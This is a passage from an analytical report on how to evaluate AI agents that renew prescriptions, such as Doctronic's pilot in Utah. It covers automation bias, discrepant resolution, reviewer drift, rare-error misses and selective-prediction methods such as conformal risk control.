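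Other studies found little or no automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four gave experts tasks that fit their own work. Many of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the answer and are often in a hurry. The studies that found the bias in experts doing realistic work had much weaker evidence for it.

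Physicians can also ignore an AI that is better than they are. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for those who could consult a language model and 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians who had copied its answers would have scored about 90%. However, the physicians in the trial had to decide when to consult the model and what to ask it. Utah's reviewers get a finished recommendation for every case, which makes it much easier to defer.

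Expertise probably protects reviewers more against an AI's errors than against its one-sided advice. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output. In Anthropic's trial, neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. But the agent in that trial was defending reasonable options, and the analysts had no error to find. A physician might reject a plainly dangerous renewal but still go along with the AI on borderline ones.

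Because these results vary so much, no general figure for d can correct a pilot's agreement rate. If Utah's physicians deferred in a fifth of cases, the formula implies they would have agreed with the AI 81% of the time on their own, instead of 85%. If they deferred in two fifths, the rate would be 75%.

### Second opinions on disagreements only

Utah's figure of 97% comes from a practice called discrepant resolution, in which only the cases where two decisions disagree get a second opinion. If s is the share of disagreements in which the second physician sides with the AI, then

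new agreement = old agreement + (1 − old agreement) × s

The new rate can't be lower than the old one, because s can't be negative. In Utah, s was about two thirds, which raised the rate from 91% to 97%. The table shows the effect on the reconstructed 100 cases, with kappa starting at the 0.61 calculated earlier.

| | First physician only | Either physician's approval counts |
|---|---|---|
| Both proceed | 65.5 | 69.8 |
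| AI recommends renewal, physician does not approve | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| AI escalates, physician would renew | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Both stop | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| **Approval of recommended renewals** | **91%** | **97%** |
| **Percent agreement** | **85%** | **89%** |
| **Kappa** | **0.61** | **0.71** |

If the second physician had also reviewed the 65.5 renewals that the AI and the first physician both approved, and had held back one in 15, the second physician would have agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations, the same as the first. That is quite possible, since the first physician held back about one in 11 of all the recommended renewals.

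The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) rejects this practice, called discrepant resolution, because it treats every matching pair of results as correct without checking any of them. "Two tests could agree and both be wrong," the FDA warns. It says an unbiased estimate of accuracy needs a reference standard to settle the disagreements and to check at least some of the matching cases. The guidance is nonbinding and covers laboratory and similar tests with two possible results, not AI agents that prescribe, but the two-by-two table is the same.

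In Utah, an expert panel could judge every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. Suppose 850 of 1,000 decisions match, and the panel checks 200 of the matches and finds that 4 were wrong. Then about 17 of the 850 are probably wrong, and discrepant resolution would have found none of them.

By the FDA's definition, a reference standard doesn't take the result of the new test into account. A physician who has seen the AI's recommendation therefore doesn't qualify, however skilled they are. The guidance reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard. For anything else, it recommends publishing the full table and two rates with confidence intervals:

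- Positive percent agreement is the share of the comparison method's positive results that the new test also calls positive.
- Negative percent agreement is the same for negative results.

If a decision to stop counts as positive, the Doctronic AI had a positive percent agreement of 75% and a negative percent agreement of 88%. These are the figures given earlier as its sensitivity and specificity, assuming the physicians were right. Counting the second physician's approvals raises positive agreement to 90% and negative agreement to 89%, so nearly all the improvement is in positive agreement, which reflects misses.

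The FDA also cautions that these rates depend on whose decisions are used as the denominator. Physicians approved 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, but the AI recommended 88% of those that physicians would have approved. The FDA discourages using overall agreement alone, whether as a percentage or as kappa.

Second opinions on disagreements are still useful for explaining them. The second opinions in Utah suggest that many of the requests for more information reflected one physician's caution more than a clear error by the AI. The 97% figure is reasonable evidence for that, but it is not a better estimate of how often the AI is right.

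### Reviewers who work for the developer

The reviewers in Utah's first five months were Doctronic's own physicians. In a May 2026 letter to Utah's AI office, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that pressure to approve quickly could turn supervision into "rubber-stamp approval". It asked regulators to require records of when clinicians intervene, override or reject the AI's output.

An employer can influence the agreement rate without telling its reviewers to agree. It chooses whom to hire, how many cases they review per hour, how prominently the screen shows the AI's recommendation and how much work an objection takes. Nothing published suggests that Doctronic told its physicians to agree, but they know that the company can reduce its review costs once the agreement rate is high enough.

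Reviewers have mixed incentives. A physician who authorizes a prescription may be held responsible for it, which is a reason for caution, and one whose job is to review renewals might be reluctant to make that job unnecessary.

The value of the state's independent evaluation will depend on whether reviewers see the AI's recommendation before they judge a case. A physician with no ties to Doctronic can still defer to a recommendation on the screen. Hiding the recommendation prevents this, even if the reviewer works for Doctronic. Similarly, if the two physicians in Nolla Health's acne pilot both start from the AI's prescription, neither judges independently of the AI, even though they are independent of each other.

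### Blinded double reading

The most direct remedy is blinded review, in which the expert decides without knowing what the agent decided. In blinded double reading, two experts do this separately for each case. If they disagree, a third expert or a discussion settles the answer before anyone compares it with the agent's. Comparing the two experts' decisions also shows how often physicians agree with each other when neither has seen the AI's recommendation.

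Blinded double reading takes much more time. Suppose a physician needs one minute to approve a recommendation and five to decide a case from the patient's information. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations then takes about 17 hours, and double reading the same cases takes about 167 hours, not counting time to settle disagreements. At $150 an hour, the cost rises from $2,500 to $25,000. A company could afford that once, before its agent starts to act alone, but could hardly afford it for every renewal.

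A cheaper option is to use random assignment, as Anthropic's trial did, to hide the AI's recommendation in a fifth of the cases. Suppose physicians agree with the AI in 95% of the 800 cases where they see its recommendation and in 85% of the 200 where they don't. The difference of 10 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 15, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. By the deference formula, physicians who saw the recommendation deferred to it in about two thirds of cases. With one physician per case, the review would take 30 hours.

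Hiding the recommendation permanently could hurt patients, because the AI may notice something that the physician missed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants identified aircraft, saw a recommendation and then confirmed or changed their answer. A control group saw no recommendation. Physicians could similarly record a decision, see the AI's and then keep or change their own before the prescription goes out. Only their first decision would count toward the agreement rate.

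The revisions can also reveal automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, describes measuring it by counting how often wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgment. A pilot can do this only if it has recorded the initial judgment. Real cases may contain too few dangerous errors to measure the bias, so the developer could add invented cases with deliberately wrong recommendations, as long as no real prescription depends on them.

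Even a blinded physician usually works from the AI's interview with the patient. If the AI never asked about bruises, both may approve the renewal because they are missing the same fact. To find such gaps, a physician would have to interview a small random sample of patients before reading anything the AI had collected. At perhaps 15 minutes each, 100 interviews would take 25 hours.

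## When reviewers, cases or the agent change

Blinded review can show how often an agent and independent physicians agree during a trial. An agreement gate then depends on that figure for months or years, while physicians check only a sample of the agent's decisions. In that time, the physicians may start to judge cases differently, other kinds of patients may ask for renewals, and the developer will almost certainly change the agent.

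### How reviewers drift

Rater drift is a change over time in how strictly or accurately the same reviewer judges the same kind of case. Most of the evidence comes from examinations, where a small group of people may score thousands of essays. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) uses the term only for changes within one scoring session and calls differences between sessions "scale instability", but later researchers use "drift" for both.

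A physician who reviews renewals might become stricter, or become more lenient and approve requests they would once have held back. They might become less accurate, perhaps from boredom, and confuse stop cases with harmless ones while approving the same share overall. Or they might change their criteria, for example by starting to treat an overdue blood test as a reason to stop.

A rater's strictness can drift within days. Congdon and McQueen (2000) tracked 16 raters who scored 8,285 elementary school students over seven days. According to Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, the same rater's strictness differed significantly during that week. With so many scores, even a small change can be statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that drift starts quickly than that it is large.

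Corrections for a rater's strictness can go out of date within months. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, estimated how strict each rater was in the clinical skills part of the US medical licensing examination, then used the estimates to adjust scores. Park reports that the adjustments worked for a month or two, but that after five or six months they were ineffective and could make the scores worse. A pilot therefore shouldn't rely on estimates of its reviewers' strictness that are six months old.

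Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, found that some raters' accuracy also changed significantly during the scoring of a 2002 Advanced Placement English literature exam, and that others changed how they used particular scores. Telling raters about their drift doesn't reliably stop it. Park describes a study in which raters received feedback on their strictness every half-day and still drifted.

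Rater drift sometimes has little effect on results. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that drift changed students' results on state tests by less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. The company has a commercial interest in this finding, but it is plausible because in a large pool, some raters become stricter while others become more lenient, and the changes can cancel out. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which covers a national examination from 2002 to 2014, reports that individual raters were not stable. In a pilot with three or four physicians, such changes may not cancel out.

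Park's simulations also suggest that changes in raters' strictness barely affect how accurately essays are classified, while changes in how well raters tell good essays from bad ones matter more. But Park's statistical model estimates each rater's strictness and adjusts for it. An agreement gate does not, so a physician who becomes more lenient approves more of the agent's misses.

### When the agent and its reviewers drift together

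If only the physicians drift, their agreement with the agent usually changes and someone may notice, but it may not change if the agent drifts in the same direction. Suppose both hold back a renewal when the patient's last kidney test is more than 12 months old, and both later start accepting tests up to 18 months old. Before and after the change, they will agree about patients whose last test was between 12 and 18 months ago.

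This could happen because the physicians get used to the agent's decisions while the developer adjusts the agent to match the physicians' approvals. To see how large the effect could be, suppose a panel has settled the right answers for 1,000 old requests, 100 of which are stop cases. An agent and a physician each decide all 1,000 separately at the start of the year and again at the end.

| | Start of year | End of year |
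|---|---|---|
| Stop cases that both catch | 75 | 55 |
| Stop cases that only the agent misses | 15 | 15 |
| Stop cases that only the physician misses | 5 | 5 |
| Stop cases that both miss | 5 | 25 |
| Harmless cases that only the agent stops | 30 | 30 |
| Harmless cases that both approve | 870 | 870 |
| **Percent agreement** | **95%** | **95%** |
| **Agent's miss rate by the physician's decisions** | **17%** | **21%** |
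| **Agent's miss rate by the panel's answers** | **20%** | **40%** |

The agent's true miss rate doubles, but the agent and the physician still disagree on exactly 50 requests, and kappa falls only from 0.72 to 0.66. The drop in stopped requests, from 90 to 70 for the physician and from 110 to 90 for the agent, is a better clue. With new patients, that drop could just mean that fewer of them were in danger, but the fixed cases rule this explanation out.

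### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Another problem for physicians who review a good agent is that they rarely see it make an error. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often because the targets are rare.

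In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) replicated the result with 20 young adults who looked for tools among toys, clothes and other objects. Half could press a key to correct their previous answer, and for this group the effect was no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the target but answered too fast. They doubted that the effect applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

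In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists at work by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Each of the 100 mammograms went to one of 14 radiologists. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session.

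| Search | Share of cases with a target | Miss rate when common | Miss rate when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 50% or 1% | 7% | 30% |
| Tools, no corrections | 50% or 2% | 10% | 31% |
| Tools, with corrections | 50% or 2% | 4% | 10% |
| Cancers in mammograms | 50% or about 1% | 12% | 30% |

Only ten people in the tool experiment could correct their answers, so the rise from 4% to 10% may well be real. The mammogram study had a different weakness, because the radiologists worked in the clinic when cancers were rare and in a laboratory when they were common. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found 7 of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed, so those 7 were visible enough to detect.

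*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. The estimated increase is probably too large, since smaller studies found larger effects. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

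Reviewers also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of danger when that kind is rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a physician who often sees overdue blood tests could still overlook the occasional patient who is bleeding.

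There is some evidence from people who check automated output. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for letters with help from a mock model that drew boxes around supposed targets. As the model became more accurate, participants did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. Reading a patient's file is a different task, though. Reviewers may also miss the worst errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people who supervised an algorithm's predictions adjusted 64% of those with small errors and 60% of those with large ones. Those supervisors were estimating how well other people had performed, and a physician may find it easier to recognize a dangerous renewal.

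The low-prevalence effect exaggerates an agent's improvement at an agreement gate. Suppose an agent's wrong approvals fall from 100 to 10 per 1,000 requests. If physicians miss 12% of the errors when they are common and 30% when they are rare, as the radiologists did, they will record 88 errors before the improvement and 7 after it. Errors will seem to have fallen by a factor of almost 13 instead of 10.

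### Criteria that change during the review

Reviewers may not know what to look for until they have seen some of the agent's work. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs with a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to start grading, but their criteria changed as they graded.

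A physician might notice at the 80th renewal, for example, that the AI never asks patients on anticoagulants whether they have fallen recently, and start holding those renewals back. Agreement would drop, although the first 79 cases had the same flaw. It would be a mistake to forbid physicians from changing their standard in this way, because they have learned something useful. But the overall agreement rate would mix two standards, so the physicians should review the early cases again under the later one.

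Reviewers' criteria can also shift without the reviewers learning anything. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories while one category gradually became rarer. People who got no feedback began to put items into that category that they would have left out before. If physicians did the same, they would object to milder and milder problems as an agent improved, and its agreement rate might not rise.

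This is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, and feedback seems to influence which of the two occurs. People who learned after each case whether they were right became more reluctant to report rare targets. In several realistic tasks, including spotting road hazards, withholding feedback removed that reluctance without producing the opposite shift. Physicians who review renewals seldom learn whether an approval was right, so we can't confidently predict which way their judgments will shift.

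The effect of one-sided feedback is easier to predict. In Utah, only renewals that the first physician had held back got a second opinion. Any first physicians who heard the results would therefore have learned when they had objected needlessly, but not when they had approved wrongly. That would tend to make them approve more.

### When the software or the patients change

A newer model isn't necessarily closer to human judgment. GPT-5.4-mini came out 11 months after GPT-4.1-mini, yet Norman and colleagues found that it agreed less with the reference labels on two of their three benchmarks. Exact match fell from 83% with the older model to 79% with the newer one on MT-Bench, and from 74% to 70% on JudgeBench. It hardly differed on RewardBench. A developer who switched models because the new one was generally more capable could make an agent worse at its particular job.

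The agreement rate can also stay the same when the agent's behavior changes. If the old version disagreed with physicians on 50 of 1,000 requests and the new version disagrees on a different 50, both agree with them 95% of the time. But the two versions made different decisions on 100 requests, and the new disagreements could be much more dangerous than the old ones.

The agreement rate can change when the patients change, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent agrees with physicians on 98% of blood-pressure renewals and 80% of anticoagulant renewals. If anticoagulants make up 5% of requests, overall agreement is 97%. If their share grows to 30%, overall agreement falls to about 93%. The type of case can matter a lot. In Norman and colleagues' results, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

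Doctronic expects its mix of cases to change. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company had left out all injectable drugs for safety but hoped to add some diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, a class that includes popular weight-loss injections, once the system had proved safe. Agreement on pills is weak evidence that the AI asks the right questions about an injection. Utah's rule that each medication group advances separately would help if the state applied it to new groups.

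The patients within a group also change over time. When a pilot starts, each case is the patient's first renewal by the AI. A year later, some patients may have had several AI renewals in a row, and more time will have passed since a physician last examined them.

### Tuning the agent to its reviewers

Tuning Doctronic's system to approve more, as co-founder Adam Oskowitz suggested, could reduce needless escalations, but it could also remove escalations that were needed.

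In the table reconstructed from Utah's percentages, the AI escalated 8.7 of every 100 requests needlessly and 19.3 rightly. Suppose tuning turns 6 of the needless escalations and 3 of the justified ones into renewals. Agreement rises from 85% to 88%, because the AI gains 6 matches and loses 3. But misses rise from 6.5 to 9.5 per 100 requests, and the miss rate rises from 25% to 37%.

Before a developer tunes an agent to reproduce physicians' approvals, agreement is at least some evidence that the agent and a physician reached the same answer independently. After tuning, a match may only show that the tuning worked. If physicians have become more lenient since the trial began, tuning the agent to their recent approvals also makes it more lenient, which produces the shared drift described above.

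As with repeated testing, luck can raise the score if the developer tunes and tests the agent on the same cases. If ten versions of an agent all have a true agreement rate of 95% and make independent errors, the best score in a sample of 250 cases will average about 97%. Real versions share many errors, so the gain would be smaller, but it would still disappear on new cases.

A developer can avoid much of this by tuning toward the answers of a blinded panel instead of individual approvals, and by testing on cases it has never used for tuning. Someone other than the developer should hold those test cases. Even a hidden set starts to influence the agent after a few rounds of rejecting one version and testing another, so the set needs new cases from time to time.

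### Checks that can detect a change

Asking physicians to decide old cases again can reveal drift. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a statewide assessment in which raters scored the first year's tests again in the second year, to separate changes in the raters from changes in the students. For renewals, the physicians shouldn't see their earlier decisions, and enough time should pass for them to forget the cases. In the mammogram study, radiologists did not report remembering cases after at least nine months.

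Rechecking only the cases a reviewer originally stopped can make their standards seem looser when they haven't changed. Suppose a physician catches 90% of stop cases, wrongly stops 2% of harmless ones, and makes these errors at random. Among 1,000 requests with 100 stop cases, the physician stops 108. If the physician later reviews only those 108 with the same standards, they will stop about 81. They will seem to have dropped a quarter of their objections, because some of the original stops happened by chance and don't recur. A random sample of all the old cases avoids this error.

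Another check is to mix cases with known answers into the reviewers' work. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, had a panel of experienced raters agree on scores for benchmark essays, then gave copies to other raters during live scoring. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how testing programs retrain or dismiss raters who do badly on such items, or rescore their work. Many countries also require airports to insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and screeners learn immediately when they have found one.

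Seeded cases may even make reviewers more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 known targets, with feedback, helped them find more of the real ones. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the added targets were of the same kind. Seeding a renewal pilot with patients who report bleeding might therefore do little to help reviewers catch drug interactions. In medical screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each image.

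Using the same seeds to measure reviewers can inflate their scores, because the seeds make stop cases more common. Becker and colleagues' additions, for example, raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If physicians perform well because of the added seeds, their score no longer applies once the seeding stops. A developer should keep adding seeds at the same rate, or add them so slowly that they barely change the prevalence, as Evans and colleagues did.

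A control chart helps distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. The developer plots a rate every month and investigates when it crosses a limit, usually three standard deviations from its normal level. In the earlier audit example, with a normal rejection rate of 9% and 100 reviews a month, the upper limit is about 17.6%. The rise to 20% would have a 73% chance of crossing it in the first month. A rise to 12% would have only a 5% chance each month, so it would take about 20 months on average to cross the limit. A cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small excesses from month to month, would typically detect this smaller rise in under a year.

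In the example of shared drift, a chart of agreement would have stayed flat at 95% all year. Charts of how often the agent and the physicians each stop a request, and of how many seeded cases each catches, might have shown the problem.

After an update, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same past requests and have physicians review only the requests where the decision changed. This takes little of the physicians' time even with 20,000 requests. The test is less complete for an agent that interviews patients, because the records contain only answers to the old version's questions. If the new version asks different questions, the developer also has to test it on new patients, with physicians reviewing its decisions before they take effect.

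## Letting the agent decide some cases and hand over the rest

A percent-agreement test is usually used to approve or reject an agent for a whole job, but an agent doesn't have to be good at every case to be useful. It could renew the prescriptions that look routine and send the others to a physician. Doctronic's AI already sends 28% of requests to a physician.

Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction. The agent, or a second model that watches it, gives each case a score. If the score passes a threshold, the agent acts alone, and otherwise it hands the case over. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, describe the two quantities that this trades off:

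- Coverage is the share of cases that the agent decides alone.
- The accepted-case error rate is the share of those cases that it gets wrong.

In Utah's first five months, coverage would have been 72% and the accepted-case error rate 9%, if the first physicians were right.

### How the threshold changes both numbers

Suppose an agent gives each of 5,000 past renewal requests a risk score from 0 to 100. It renews those that score at or below a set threshold and hands over the rest. A blinded panel has found 50 of the requests dangerous, so renewing any of them is a severe error.

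| Highest score the agent accepts | Requests accepted | Coverage | Severe errors | Severe-error rate among accepted requests | Share of dangerous requests renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 40% | 2 | 0.10% | 4% |
| 20 | 3,000 | 60% | 6 | 0.20% | 12% |
| 35 | 4,000 | 80% | 13 | 0.33% | 26% |
| 50 | 4,500 | 90% | 22 | 0.49% | 44% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 100% | 50 | 1.00% | 100% |

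A looser threshold saves more of the physicians' time but allows more errors. The last column is the miss rate. At a threshold of 50, fewer than 1 in 200 renewals is a severe error, but the agent still renews 22 of the 50 dangerous requests.

If the limit on severe errors is 0.5% of accepted requests, the loosest threshold in the table that meets it is 50. A developer who chooses 50 runs about an even chance that the true rate is above the limit, because the observed rate, 0.49%, is barely under it.

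### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests. Their method needs a calibration set, which is a sample of cases with known answers that nobody used to train the agent. Here it is the 5,000 requests. The loss is 1 for a severe error and 0 for a correct renewal, averaged over the accepted requests only. The developer fixes the limit (0.5%) and the acceptable risk of wrongly passing a threshold (5%) in advance, then proceeds as follows:

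1. Start with the strictest threshold and assume that its true severe-error rate is above 0.5%.
2. Calculate how likely it would be to see so few severe errors if the true rate were exactly 0.5%.
3. If that probability is 5% or less, reject the assumption, pass the threshold and move to the next one.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

The probabilities for the first three thresholds are 0.7%, 0.3% and 0.8%, so all three thresholds pass. At a threshold of 35, we would see 13 or fewer severe errors about 7% of the time even if the true rate were 0.5%, so the test stops there. The agent may renew requests with scores up to 20, which gives it 60% coverage instead of the 90% the naive choice allowed.

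In at least 95% of calibration sets, this procedure chooses a threshold whose true severe-error rate is at most 0.5%. This guarantee holds however good or bad the agent is, though a bad agent will have low or zero coverage.

The order of the tests has to be fixed beforehand, and the first threshold must accept enough cases. If it accepted only 200 requests, an agent whose error rate was exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of making no errors, so even a result with no errors would fail and testing would stop there. Alternatively, one can test all the thresholds separately and divide the 5% among them. With 50 thresholds, each would have to pass at 0.1%, and none of those in the table would.

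Dividing the risk among many combinations of thresholds can make a limit much harder to pass. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) tested whether a model could silence false alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, in intensive care. When they divided the risk among 885 combinations, only 1 of 15 runs passed a 5% limit on separate calibration data. When they used another part of the data to choose a coarser set of thresholds, 8 passed.

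### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a simpler method with a weaker guarantee. For a limit on severe errors, it chooses the loosest threshold at which

(severe errors + 1) / (calibration cases + 1) ≤ limit

We add 1 to the numerator to treat the next case as a severe error, which is the worst outcome. In our example, a threshold of 50 gives 23/5,001, or 0.46%, so it passes, with coverage of 90%.

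This guarantee is weaker for two reasons. It limits only the average severe-error rate across the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the true rate at the chosen threshold can exceed the limit much more than 5% of the time. The rate is also calculated over all requests, including those the agent hands over. If the agent accepted only a fifth of requests, a limit of 0.5% on all requests would allow 2.5% of its own renewals to be severe errors.

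The method can't simply divide errors by the number of accepted requests. Its proof requires that the loss never fall as the threshold loosens, but the error rate among accepted requests can fall if the newly accepted ones are mostly safe. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the average loss can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

### Deciding when to trust an AI judge

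Much recent work applies these ideas to language models that grade other models' answers. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) aimed for at least 90% agreement with the majority of human raters on which of two summaries was better. A cheap model judged first, and a stronger model took over if the cheap model's confidence was too low. If even GPT-4's confidence was too low, the system left the comparison undecided.

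With 500 calibration cases, the system decided 55.7% of comparisons and reached the 90% target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, about as often as guaranteed. A GPT-4 threshold chosen from the observed agreement rate covered slightly more comparisons (57.7%) but reached the target in only 47.5% of the splits. In a separate test on chatbot answers, people agreed with each other less on the comparisons the system handed over (82%) than on those it decided (90%).

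A stricter error limit can sharply reduce coverage, the share of cases the agent decides. In *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), four open-weight judges had to keep their average error among accepted verdicts below 10%. Their error rates were 9.7 to 9.9%, and coverage ranged from 25% to 98% depending on the judge and the benchmark. When the limit was 5%, coverage on MT-Bench fell to between 2% and 7%. Badshah and colleagues had also removed the comparisons that people called ties, which are probably among the hardest.

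A judge can evaluate an uncertain case in a second way before abstaining. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), this raised coverage, and the observed error stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested.

All of these guarantees concern agreement with human labels, so they don't cover errors that the judge and the people share.

### Alarms and phone agents

Silencing an alarm or tapping "Send" is closer to what an agent does. With genuine alarms limited to 5% of those silenced, Syed and Yasaei's model silenced 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones on the standard test set. In their larger set of experiments, raising the limit from 5% to 10% increased the share of genuine alarms silenced from 2.4% to 16%, though only 6.8% of the silenced alarms were genuine. A hospital that looked only at the certified number, the share of silenced alarms that were genuine,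 could easily miss that increase.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A separate model scores the risk of each proposed action, and actions above a threshold go to another model, which can abort, ask the user or tell the agent to reconsider. With a 5% limit, the agent carried out 89.95% of 1,075 held-out actions automatically. Harmful actions that it carried out made up 2.42% of all 1,075.

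However, another of their analyses reports 93.30% coverage and 5.67% harm at the same threshold, which is above the harm limit. If both analyses describe the same 1,075 actions, as they appear to, the second model released 36 actions that the threshold had blocked, and about 35 of those were harmful. The guarantee covers the threshold but not what happens to a case after the handover. A hurried physician who approves most escalated renewals could undo the protection in the same way.

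The results were also mixed on a benchmark of 150 harmful tasks. Harmful steps that the agent carried out made up 4.4% of all its steps with CORA and 3.6% without it. But the agent carried out far more of its steps with CORA, and a smaller share of the steps it carried out were harmful (5.3% against 6.4%).

### When future cases differ from the calibration cases

Both methods assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Learn then Test requires independent draws from the same population. Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the next case wouldn't change their joint probability. If the population changes, the guarantee no longer applies, and neither method detects the change.

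In the renewal example, suppose 150 of the 3,000 requests accepted at a threshold of 20 are for anticoagulants, and 4 of the 6 severe errors are among them. The severe-error rate is then 2.7% for anticoagulants and 0.07% for everything else. If anticoagulants grew from 5% to 30% of accepted requests, the overall rate would rise from 0.2% to about 0.85%, above the 0.5% limit.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports that with one threshold for all questions, the error rate exceeded a 10% limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups shifted. Even without a shift, it exceeded the limit in 11% of trials with Qwen3-4B, although the method was supposed to fail at most 5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the small calibration set. Another likely reason is that the method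 searched 100 thresholds without correcting for the search.

Some shifts do little damage. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one set of chatbots and tested them on answers from others, and the judges still reached the target in more than 90% of splits. A developer who knows how the mix of cases has changed can also give more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. Feng and colleagues do this for phone apps but don't claim it fully restores the guarantee.

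### Limits for each class of action

The anticoagulant patients were in danger even before the mix changed. The overall severe-error rate of 0.2% was well within the limit, but one in 38 anticoagulant renewals was a severe error. A guarantee about the average doesn't protect any particular group, and selective prediction can widen the gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this widening "an insidious failure mode" because average accuracy generally improves as the model declines more cases.

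Syed and Yasaei found such a group among the alarms. When a patient's record had no usable signal from a pulse or blood-pressure sensor, 7.5% of the silenced alarms were genuine, compared with 2.9% when all the signals were present. The overall rate stayed within the 5% limit every time.

Setting a separate limit and threshold for each class of action keeps safe renewals of one drug from offsetting dangerous renewals of another, but it takes a lot of data. To pass a 0.5% limit, the agent needs 598 accepted anticoagulant requests with no severe errors, and collecting them would take about 20,000 random requests at the rate in our example. If ten drug classes must all meet their limits with 95% confidence overall, dividing the allowed 5% chance of error among them raises the number to about 1,060 accepted requests per class.

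Separate limits also reduce coverage. When Salem and colleagues set thresholds by question difficulty as well as overall, Qwen3-4B stayed within the limit in all 500 trials but answered only 48% of the questions instead of 85%. A developer can sometimes avoid most of that loss by handing over a whole class of cases. In our example, sending every anticoagulant request to a physician lowers coverage from 60% to 57% and removes four of the six severe errors.

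Classes can also reflect how bad an error would be. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the estimated probability that an agent's next step is wrong by the harm it would do, and also considers whether the step can be undone. The agent may then act directly, check first, try the step in a sandbox, ask a question, request approval or decline. Expected harm adds up across steps even if the errors are related, so a 50-step task with an expected harm of 0.001 per step has a total expected harm of 0.05. A limit on each step can therefore leave the whole task dangerous. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found safety violations later in a task even when the predictions about individual actions had been verified.

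### Limits that need no score

Some limits, such as the exclusion of controlled substances and flecainide from Doctronic's pilot, don't depend on how confident the agent is. A pharmacist can check whether such a rule was followed by reading the drug's name, and the agent's reasoning can't override it.

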